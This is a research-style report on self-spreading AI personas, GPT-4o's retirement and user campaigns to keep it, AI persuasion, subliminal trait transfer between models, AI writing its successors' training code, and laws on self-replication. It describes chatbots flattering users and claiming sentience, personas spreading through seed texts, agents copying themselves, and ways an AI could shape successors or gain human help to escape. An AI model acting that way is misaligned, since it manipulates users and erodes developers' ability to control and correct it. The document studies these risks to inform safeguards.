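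In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label the messages, and in a sample, its labels matched the majority view of human raters about 78% of the time. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied sentience in about 21%. When a chatbot made such a claim, the rest of the conversation tended to run more than 50% longer.

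Some participants used rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. The message served the same purpose as a spore, and the case shows that people will do this privately without belonging to any movement.

These logs are much better evidence of what happens inside a conversation than Reddit posts are, but they are no more representative. The team looked for people who had suffered harm, found many of them through a support group, and left out logs that showed no delusions, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. The team also didn't measure whether participants passed a persona on to anyone else. Claims of sentience might explain the longer conversations by keeping people talking, or they might come up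 more in chats that would have been long anyway.

The two sources seem to disagree about romance. Lopez was surprised to find that romantic or sexual roleplay did not appear to be a factor, while Moore and colleagues found that conversations ran more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Both findings could be right if romance helps a persona last without making its user more likely to advertise it.

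### Does the route determine the harm?

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user it depends on. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on hers, draws predictions from the biology of parasites. It argues that what reproduces is a pattern of information carried by both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that badly harms its users, so friendliness is poor evidence of safety.

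A parasite that takes more from its host can spread faster, but it spreads less overall if the host collapses too soon. Suppose one persona gets its user to post ten seeds a month, and the user burns out after two months. A second persona gets only one post a month but keeps its user for three years. The first yields 20 posts and the second 36. If the first user posted 20 seeds a month instead, the first persona would yield 40 posts, more than the second.

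From this trade-off the essay derives a prediction for each route:

- Personas that persist through long private relationships should become fairly mild, since they need a user who can keep coming back.
- Personas that spread through public posting can do more harm, because the user only has to stay well enough to post.
- Personas that reach later models through training data hardly depend on the user's health once the text is online.
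- Personas that pass directly between AI systems face no pressure to spare people at all.

The essay predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to a different route of spread. It also predicted that behaviour that helps a persona spread, such as seeking continuity, would outlast decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols. Attempts to suppress personas would produce subtler ones within months, and cases would increasingly be either very mild or very harmful. The essay proposed checking for strains in late 2026. If the personas still looked uniform then, that would be evidence against strong selection.

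There is little sign of strains so far. Lopez described much the same themes and projects in March 2026 as in September 2025, though she was following many of the same accounts. Around half of the accounts she tracked stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, whereas a pattern under strong selection should have adapted. The severe harm that Moore and colleagues found in long private relationships also seems to conflict with the theory. But they selected participants for harm, so their sample can't show whether such relationships are usually mild.

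An experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues partly tests the prediction about decoration. They passed ideas down chains of up to ten AI agents, each of which met the next only briefly. In one chain, a message about AI rights lost its position on rights but kept the request to treat the next "mind" as real and pass the request on. The part that produced copies survived and the original cause faded, as the theory predicts. But talk of resonance and consciousness kept returning because models tend to produce it, so these themes may be less arbitrary than decoration, a possibility the essay had allowed for.

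A fair test would need to sample cases from each route and follow them over time. According to the essay, there may also be too few generations for strains to form if the affected population stays small.

### Sincere concern

The most searching criticism of Lopez came from a commenter who asked what the experience was like for the people involved. A user who believes that a sentient being is trapped in a chatbot and will vanish when the conversation ends would be posting odd texts as an act of charity, perhaps a misguided one. Such a user helps willingly, whereas parasites don't normally have their hosts' consent. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that describes how the Bible causes people to copy it but leaves out that Christians think it is true.

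Lopez agreed that most users act from ordinary motives such as altruism and curiosity, and that some of these relationships are just unusual friendships with nothing wrong in them. But she didn't think good motives ruled out parasitism. An ant infected with cordyceps, a fungus that steers the ant to spread its spores, might feel happy about it, and the fungus would still be a parasite. She also thought that many users acted partly from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had planted and encouraged. Another commenter replied that the AI had more likely reinforced a feeling that was already there.

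Her reply is sound on the definition. If a relationship damages someone and also leads them to spread its cause, their good intentions don't undo the damage. But the reply depends heavily on that damage, and her evidence for it is thin. She judged most cases harmful from reading posts, and she withheld details of users' delusions to protect their privacy, so outsiders can't check the claim.

The critic's point matters more for remedies. If people spread seeds because of what they believe about the AI, changing their minds may work better than blocking their posts. CivAI quotes a user who had thought for six months that an AI might be conscious. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the story. The user then confronted ChatGPT, which agreed that it had been trying to please. Lopez warns that this confession may itself have been an attempt to please, though it was enough to change the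 user's mind.

### Keeping an AI system going on purpose

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints filling the ChatGPT subreddit almost immediately, some from people whose work routines had broken and others from people who had grown attached to the older model's character. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI agreed within 24 hours to bring the model back because so many paying customers had asked for it.

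An OpenAI employee known online as roon remarked that many of the messages asking him to restore GPT-4o were clearly written by GPT-4o. Lopez first attributed the campaign's success to luck but later became less sure. The messages show that the model's writing was part of the campaign that saved it, but not that the model started the campaign, since people who love a chatbot will naturally use it to write their letters. Either way, users kept an AI system running after its owner had decided to stop, without the system copying any files.

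If GPT-4o was gone for only about a day before OpenAI restored it, its absence can't fully explain why half of Lopez's accounts stopped posting over the following months. GPT-5 had become the default, and many users may never have switched back. OpenAI also worked against the personas in other ways, and some users may have lost interest.

GPT-4o's second retirement lasted. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had restored GPT-4o after the first retirement because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the new decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had broken a promise to give plenty of notice. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more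 than 21,000 people signed a petition. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be about 190,000 people by Lopez's 2025 figure of 190 million daily users. Small adds that the company was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that named the model.

This time OpenAI kept to its decision, and users looked elsewhere. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) describes users advising one another on how to move their companions to other models, most often Anthropic's Claude. Copycat services also appeared, including just4o.chat, which let people import their saved memories, according to Particle News' *OpenAI ends GPT-4o in ChatGPT prompting backlash and copycat services*. The retirement removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but the model kept running because OpenAI still sold access to software developers, as its help page *Retiring GPT-4o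 and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

Lopez also preserves personas. She invites people who want to leave an unhealthy relationship with an AI to send her its persona file, which she stores, and she has considered running the personas together in a community if she can raise the money. A stored file does not reproduce by itself, and knowing that it exists may make it easier for someone to leave the relationship. A running community would be riskier if the personas could contact anyone outside it.

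A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* said that some people are also trying to launch agents that fund themselves. The commenter argued that selection among such agents would favour those that earn money, run copies of themselves and gain influence over people, and that a company could not train these tendencies away in its next model. There is no good evidence yet of an agent that combines a persona's influence over people with the ability to run itself. The combination would be worrying because a devoted user can supply much of what an escaped agent lacks, including money and a legal name.

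### What it takes to stop a seed

A made-up example shows where a remedy could act. Suppose 200 people read a post that contains a seed. Two per cent of them try it, it works for half of those, and 30% of the people it works for post it again. Four people try the seed, two get a persona, and on average 0.6 new posts result. R is 0.6, and the seed dies out. If everyone who reposts it does so twice, R is 1.2 and it spreads. In general,

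R = readers × share who try it × share it works for × share who repost it × posts each

Only the one-half figure has any evidence behind it, from Lopez's handful of trials. The other inputs are invented. The 30% happens to match the share of her cases that reached a project, but the true figure is probably lower, because many of those projects involved no seeds and she found her cases among people who already posted in public.

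| Situation | Readers | Try it | Works | Repost | Posts each | R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One post each | 200 | 2% | 50% | 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Two posts each | 200 | 2% | 50% | 30% | 2 | 1.2 |
| The model plays the character half as often | 200 | 2% | 25% | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Warnings halve the number who try | 200 | 1% | 50% | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Without memory, fewer users grow attached | 200 | 2% | 50% | 20% | 2 | 0.8 |
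| Moderators halve the audience | 100 | 2% | 50% | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| The seed moves to a smaller, keener forum | 50 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 2 | 1.5 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves R. The choice between remedies therefore depends on which factor people can change most reliably and with the least burden on everyone else.

R does not count personas that appear without a seed. If S of these appear each month and R stays below 1, the monthly total settles at S/(1 − R). With 100 spontaneous cases a month and an R of 0.6, there would be 250 cases a month. Cutting the spontaneous cases to ten would reduce the total to 25, even if people kept sharing seeds as before. If most personas start spontaneously, the company that trains the model has more influence over the total than any forum moderator.

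### The price of each remedy

Making models less flattering is probably the best place to start, since it would reduce both the spontaneous cases and the success of seeds. Most users would lose little, because an honest answer is usually more useful than praise. Making models refuse to play any unusual character would go further, but it would make them worse for people who write fiction, want company or like to talk about religion. *Persona Parasitology* warns against removing all personality from models, and predicts that training them to deny having a persona would mostly fail and might backfire.

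*Persona self replication experiment*, which tested whether a persona can move between models, reports that OpenAI first trained its models not to support "awakened" personas and later sent suspicious conversations to a different model. Rerouting takes away users' choice of model in the middle of a conversation, and some complained. A company that does this should at least tell the user.

Turning off memory is a weaker measure. It makes a persona harder to maintain, but Moore and colleagues' participants manually carried theirs from chat to chat. It would also inconvenience people who want a chatbot to remember their work or allergies. Letting users see and delete what the system has stored would restrict nobody. Memory may matter more for agents. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents passed on a self-spreading message 55% of the time when they had stored it in the file defining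 their personality, and 17% of the time when they had stored it in another file. Stopping agents from rewriting the personality file would be a sensible precaution, though it would make them less adaptable.

Removing posts from a large forum reduces their audience, but R can rise if the users regroup somewhere more sympathetic, as in the last row of the table. That effect should fade once most people in the new forum already have a persona, because few new recruits are left. Moderation also restricts speech, some of it legitimate politics. Lopez says she is most comfortable with the campaigning for AI rights, which is mostly open about its aims. A rule against mass posting of AI-written text would catch most of the spam without banning an opinion.

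Retiring a model is the most drastic option for the people attached to it, and some grieved for GPT-4o as they would for a partner. Longer notice would have been kinder but would also have given users more time to prepare a move to another model. Anthropic has promised not to delete its models' weights, and Lopez approves, partly because the promise might make a model try less hard to avoid retirement. Ending public access but keeping the weights slows the spread just as much as deleting them would, as long as nobody steals them.

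Of these measures, warnings restrict people least. Adding one paragraph about ideas that try to spread themselves to an AI agent's standing instructions gave it almost total protection, and a warned agent sometimes talked an affected one out of such an idea. People, however, may ignore a warning or take it as an insult. CivAI quotes a user who says they now talk almost only to AI because of bullying on a ChatGPT forum. A short, neutral note seems worth testing, either beside a seed or from the chatbot when someone pastes one in. It would reach people before they had grown attached, when changing their minds should be easiest.

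### Why a persona can change provider

No company can end the spread alone, because a persona's description is text. The user has a copy, can give it to another company's model, and has reason to keep adjusting it until the answers sound right. Lopez found that almost any model will play a spiral persona if the user tries to get one, though GPT-4o was practically the only one to produce them unprompted. One commenter on her essay said that a short text had brought back the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the character.

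These moves are often disappointing. *Persona self replication experiment* reports that pasting an old conversation into a different model doesn't reliably bring back the same character. The researchers tested whether retraining the new model would help. They took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained a version of GPT-4o to support it. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then chose what a second, ordinary GPT-4o should learn. Each model rated several descriptions of its own identity from −2 to 2, and the researchers compared the rating for the awakened persona with the average for the others. The ordinary model initially rated the persona 1.08 points below that average. After training, it rated the persona 1.38 points above the average, without any prompt to remind it.

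Training a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3, had much less effect, raising the score only from 0.25 to 0.42. The researchers also tested whether the persona could tell its own answers from a copy's. It succeeded 58% of the time with the retrained GPT-4o and 52% with Llama, hardly better than guessing. But an untrained GPT-4o given only the persona's prompt fooled it in 39 of 50 trials. Since the prompt alone was enough to pass, the recognition test doesn't show much about what the training added. The ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that training can transfer a persona to new weights fairly well within one family of models but only weakly outside it.

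The researchers attribute the end of the 2025 wave to three conditions. OpenAI controlled the model's weights and hardware, it was willing to train against the personas, and other developers did not offer them a refuge. The last two conditions depend on companies' choices, and a competitor could profit by choosing differently. The developer's control would disappear if a model like GPT-4o had open weights, because admirers could keep running the original and the developer could not retire it.

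## Could an AI system get people to build its successors?

Developers usually have a newer model ready when they retire an old one, and the old model may have helped to make it. The old model could have persuaded people to build the new one, written text that ended up in its training data, produced training data for it directly, or done some of the research and programming. AI systems already do much of this work, and experiments show that traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. There is no good evidence yet that an AI system has deliberately passed its aims on to a successor.

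| Route | What the successor may inherit | How faithfully | Must the system intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading people | Aims or a manner that people agree to keep | Loosely, because people do the building | Yes if it argues its case, no if people simply like it |
| Text in training data | Opinions, style, beliefs about AI | Very loosely, unless the text is concentrated | No |
| Producing training data | Preferences, skills, hidden habits | Partly, and best when both models share a base | No |
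| Research and programming | Whatever the training data, scoring and tests reward | Anything from nothing to a close match | No, since mistakes carry over too |

### Persuading people

In the best-known test of whether an AI system could talk people into something dangerous, a human played the AI. In 2002 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took the role of a superhuman AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer "gatekeeper" decided whether to let it out. They talked by private text chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played one game in March, promising to pay the gatekeeper $10 for keeping the AI confined, and another in July, promising $20. According to the wiki page *AI-box experiment*, he won both but lost two of three later games.

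Three wins in five games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether what persuaded the gatekeepers would work with real stakes. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His suggested rules let one gatekeeper decide and forbid that person to stop talking, whereas a company's decision to train a new model involves many people who can walk away. He did suggest trying the game with a committee.

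*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

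The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans they were compared with. They beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them only narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to roughly that length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

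The fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. These effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

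The researchers told the AI what to argue for, so these results measure its ability to persuade and don't show that any AI system would campaign for a successor. The participants were paid strangers with little at stake, while a developer's staff can check claims and consult colleagues. But the staff may talk to the model every day, and the experiments did not test repeated persuasion. An effect that fades could still be enough, because approval for an expensive training run may take only one meeting. A model can also win support without arguing for anything, as GPT-4o did when its users campaigned to bring it back.

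### Text that reaches the next model

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and AI systems write a growing share of that text. Many of the spiral-persona manifestos described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* were attempts to exploit this.

Such text makes up a tiny part of the training data. If users posted 10,000 manifestos of 2,000 tokens each and a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the manifestos would contribute 20 million tokens, or one in 750,000. Filters for spam and duplicates would probably remove many of them. A new model might learn that such personas exist and be able to imitate one on request, as it can imitate many other characters, but this is very different from adopting the persona's aims.

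Concentrated text has much more influence. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had a language model write documents that presented one animal as people's favorite. They then fine-tuned small models on these documents, meaning they gave already trained models further training on them. The small models adopted the preference, even with only about 500 documents. An outsider can't easily arrange this, but a developer does something similar whenever it fine-tunes a new model on an older one's writing.

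### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can pick up traits even when the output contains no reference to them. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

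Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that the two models share at the start. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J describe how the output responds to small changes in the weights, so that the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. A training step of size η that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

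ηJᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. Each step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even when the input is a list of numbers. If a liking for cats is part of what changed in the teacher, the student tends to acquire some of it along the way. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, and the argument would no longer guarantee this.

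Several tests support the idea that the two models need a common base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the open-weight model families OLMo and Qwen. However, Tang and her co-authors found weak transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparable untreated student, and the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

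Transfer between different models was more reliable when the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the words it chooses. A preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Tang and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models this way. A shared base therefore makes inheritance much stronger in many cases, but it is not necessary.

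Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect as a whole. They found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the researchers kept the standard opening instruction used in its training, but in only 13% when they left it out. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect does not require LoRA. Even so, a trait that appears in one laboratory's set-up may not appear in another's.

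A fondness for wolves would not matter much in a successor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits. They trained one teacher model to count letters, and a student model improved at counting after learning from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. They trained a second teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and steered a third towards cheating at computer chess. The students of these two teachers were trained only on numbers. Every student shared a base model with its teacher.

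| Trait | Before training | Teacher | Student | Share of the teacher's gain passed on | Share left after three generations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting letters correctly | 27% | 95% | 60% | 48% | 11% |
| French after a female name | 0% (assumed) | 96% | 24% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Cheating at chess | 11% | 100% | 58% | 53% | 15% |

The figures in the last column depend on each student teaching the next and passing on the same share. If that happened, these traits would nearly die out within a few generations unless something renewed them. Real successions might preserve more, because developers use larger and more varied data, some of it related to the trait. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this. They describe their results as proof that such transfer can happen, but do not claim that it matters in commercial training. They also tried to pass letter counting to a model from another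 family, and it did not transfer.

A trait can also change as it passes from the teacher model to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found strong transfer among similar ones. Students sometimes picked up a preference for a similar colour more strongly than for the teacher's favourite.

### AI systems that do the building

The old model can also write the code that trains the new one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

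These figures are Anthropic's own and count lines of code. Its system for attributing lines has gaps, though Anthropic thinks this makes the 80% an underestimate. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. As Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune, the company was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to present its technology as highly advanced.

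The number of lines is a poor guide to who decides what the next model will be like. Anthropic says people still set the goals, and that Claude remains much weaker at choosing them. To measure Claude's judgement, the company took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path, and asked various Claude models what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often help when a researcher has gone wrong, but it can't yet replace one who is doing well.

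An AI system can do much more when it has a clear goal. In April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

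None of this shows Claude steering a successor towards aims of its own. But the opportunity is growing, because some of the code Claude writes determines what a new model learns. Programs select the model's training data, score its answers during training, and test it before release. An agent could give its successor a bad habit by making a mistake in a scoring program. An agent acting deliberately could in principle try to copy its own traits much more closely than subliminal learning does by accident. People review the code, but Anthropic says reviewing has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it.

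Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Whether that happens depends on how much of a flaw each generation passes on. Let m be how often a model shows the flaw, h the share of this that the next model inherits, and s the amount that each round of training adds from other causes. Then

m(next) = h × m + s

If h is below 1, the flaw settles at s/(1 − h). With s at 1%, that is 2% when h is 0.5 and 10% when h is 0.9. If h is above 1, the flaw grows with every generation. This could happen if a flawed model also weakened the tests meant to catch the flaw. In the letter-counting and chess experiments h was about 0.5, but those students only imitated their teachers. A model that helps design its successor's training could have a very different h, and it would be worth measuring h in that case before developers hand over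 more of that work.

### Controlling what a successor inherits

Developers build successors deliberately, whereas an escaped copy spreads against its developer's wishes. People want better models and will pay for them without any AI system persuading them to, especially when their competitors are building better models too. Safeguards on what successors inherit can't remove that demand, but they can help developers choose which traits carry over. Some traits, such as honesty, are worth keeping.

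**Tracing and filtering training data.** A developer could record which model wrote each piece of its training data and remove anything that promotes a model's survival. This would remove most manifestos but would not stop subliminal learning, which occurred in experiments even after researchers had filtered out every mention of the trait. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models. No reviewer would detect a preference for dogs from some numbers appearing slightly too often.

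Records of where data came from would still be valuable. If a developer discovered a serious flaw in an old model, it could find everything the model had written and exclude it from the successor's training data. But companies use AI-written data because it improves their models, so they would be reluctant to discard it on suspicion alone. Text from the open web often has no such record.

**Using unrelated models.** Subliminal learning is usually weaker between models with different bases, so a developer could have one family of models produce the training data and another check the results. A successor trained from scratch already has new starting weights, which should limit what it picks up from its predecessor's data. The risk is greater when a developer builds both models by fine-tuning the same base. But an unrelated teacher brings traits of its own, and it isn't always safer. In 13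 of the 30 pairs of different models that Tang and colleagues tested, it passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base.

Developers may resist using an unrelated teacher if their own best model produces better data. An unrelated checker is easier to accept, because the developer can keep its data and pay only for the checking. Such a check would be useful for evidence like Anthropic's, which relied on one Claude to judge another's suggestions and to judge whether Claude had succeeded at coding tasks. A bias they shared could affect both the work and the assessment of it.

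**Auditing the new model.** An audit looks for inherited traits in the finished system, however it acquired them. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that societies will need tools to verify that the work of AI systems matches human intentions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one such tool that already works in the laboratory. It identifies traits that a student model acquired through subliminal learning from the changes in the student's weights, without needing the training data. The tool compares those changes with directions in the base model that correspond to particular words. The auditor therefore needs access to the base model, and the method may work less well for a trait that no single word describes.

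Ordinary questioning can easily miss a trait that depends on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues' student models never answered in French unless the prompt contained a female name. Suppose a rarer trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000 and works 24% of the time. An auditor who tried 1,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing the behaviour, and one who tried a million would have about a 90% chance. Auditors should test the model with the same opening instructions it saw in training, since Nief and colleagues found that a trait can nearly disappear without them. They should also look for traits that resemble the old model's, as well as exact matches.

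Audits conflict least with the demand for better models, because a developer can build a new model and then fix any problems found. Audit findings are harder to act on when customers like a trait the model has inherited. If an audit found that a new model had inherited its predecessor's habit of flattering people, a company whose customers enjoyed the flattery might decide not to remove it.

People could decide what a successor should value before asking the current model for its view. They could still consult it on technical questions, but limit it to short answers and check the facts independently. The persuasion experiments support this precaution, since limiting the AI's length and speed removed its advantage over coached debaters. Requiring several people to agree would also help, particularly if some of them had not discussed the question with the model.

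Such a rule is easy to adopt, but it would be hard to enforce in a company whose staff work with the model all day and may have absorbed its opinions already. It also does nothing about customers who want the next model to be like the current one. Even a committee that had never spoken to the model would probably vote to build a successor, and might keep many of the old model's traits because they sell. But the rule can make people write down which traits they mean to keep, and why, so that an auditor can compare the new model with that list.

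## Which rules forbid self-replication, and what do they leave out?

The clearest ban on AI self-replication comes from a group of scientists and isn't binding. The main rules in the European Union, California and New York require large developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to report certain incidents, but they don't ban models that can copy themselves. None of these texts does much about copying that people approve, host or carry out themselves.

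### What the scientists proposed

In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed several red lines, meaning limits that no AI system should cross. The first red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any system that can reproduce or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

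The statement is stricter than it looks, because it covers what a system can do and requires assistance as well as approval. The Qwen models in the Palisade tests had approval, in the form of a prompt, but copied themselves without help. Read literally, the statement already prohibits several open-weight models, and nobody can recall them.

Later versions are looser. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. This wording covers what a system does and does not mention assistance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but does not name any. Its FAQ gives the example of a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate "without explicit human authorization".

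The difference matters for the user who told her OpenClaw agent to copy itself and went to sleep. She authorised the copy but didn't help make it, so her agent would cross the Beijing line even though its replication was authorised. Someone who deliberately released an AI worm could also claim to have authorised every copy, so a workable ban would have to specify whose approval counts. It should at least require the consent of the receiving computer's owner and a named person who is responsible for the copy afterwards.

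The Beijing scientists also proposed ways to enforce their red lines. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and countries with weak rules would lose access to global markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later repeated that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the Beijing proposal.

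MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a related warning from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, that AI shows a self-accelerating trend towards "recursive self-improvement". The warning is evidence that Chinese institutions take the danger seriously, but it doesn't forbid self-replication or require anyone to prevent it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has more than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The organisations that signed include Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 completed the replication procedure in Zhou and Freeman's device tests. Signing did not commit Z.ai to anything on replication, because the campaign endorses no particular red line. The organisers report that loss of control came up in every workshop they held after the launch. The Future Society's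 *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also lists loss of control, although not every participant agreed with the specific red lines it proposes.

The organisers point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. It shows that rival states can accept intrusive checks. But inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile and watch it being destroyed, whereas a government that deletes a model's weights can't prove that it kept no copy. Inspections would work better for data centres and for models that developers haven't yet released.

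The United States and China agreed on one specific limit in 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The campaign notes that Donald Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at a summit in 2026. A ban on replication would be harder to honour than the nuclear agreement, because each government controls its own arsenal but not everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

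### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who led its drafting, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, but companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's obligations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The code lists self-replication as a possible cause of loss of control.

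The European Commission's code also has the most useful reporting rule. If a model takes its own weights out of secure storage, or the company has good reason to suspect that it has, the company must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if no one was hurt. Signatories must also keep a register of every stored copy of an unreleased model's weights and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. The register and alert requirements end when a company publishes the weights.

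California and New York have laws with nearly identical definitions. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first. New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then rewrote the state's RAISE Act along the same lines. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

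Neither law mentions replication. The closest phrase is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Such evasion counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The laws don't define evasion or loss of control any further.

The rules on reporting are narrower still. Developers must report an escape of weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or amounts to a catastrophe on the scale just described. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that openly copied itself to a rented server without hurting anyone would therefore not trigger a report in either state. The break-in at Hugging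 Face in July probably would not have triggered one, unless OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way or caused enormous damage.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted the "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A model acting on its own, without a user's request, could also count. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, the bill would also have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

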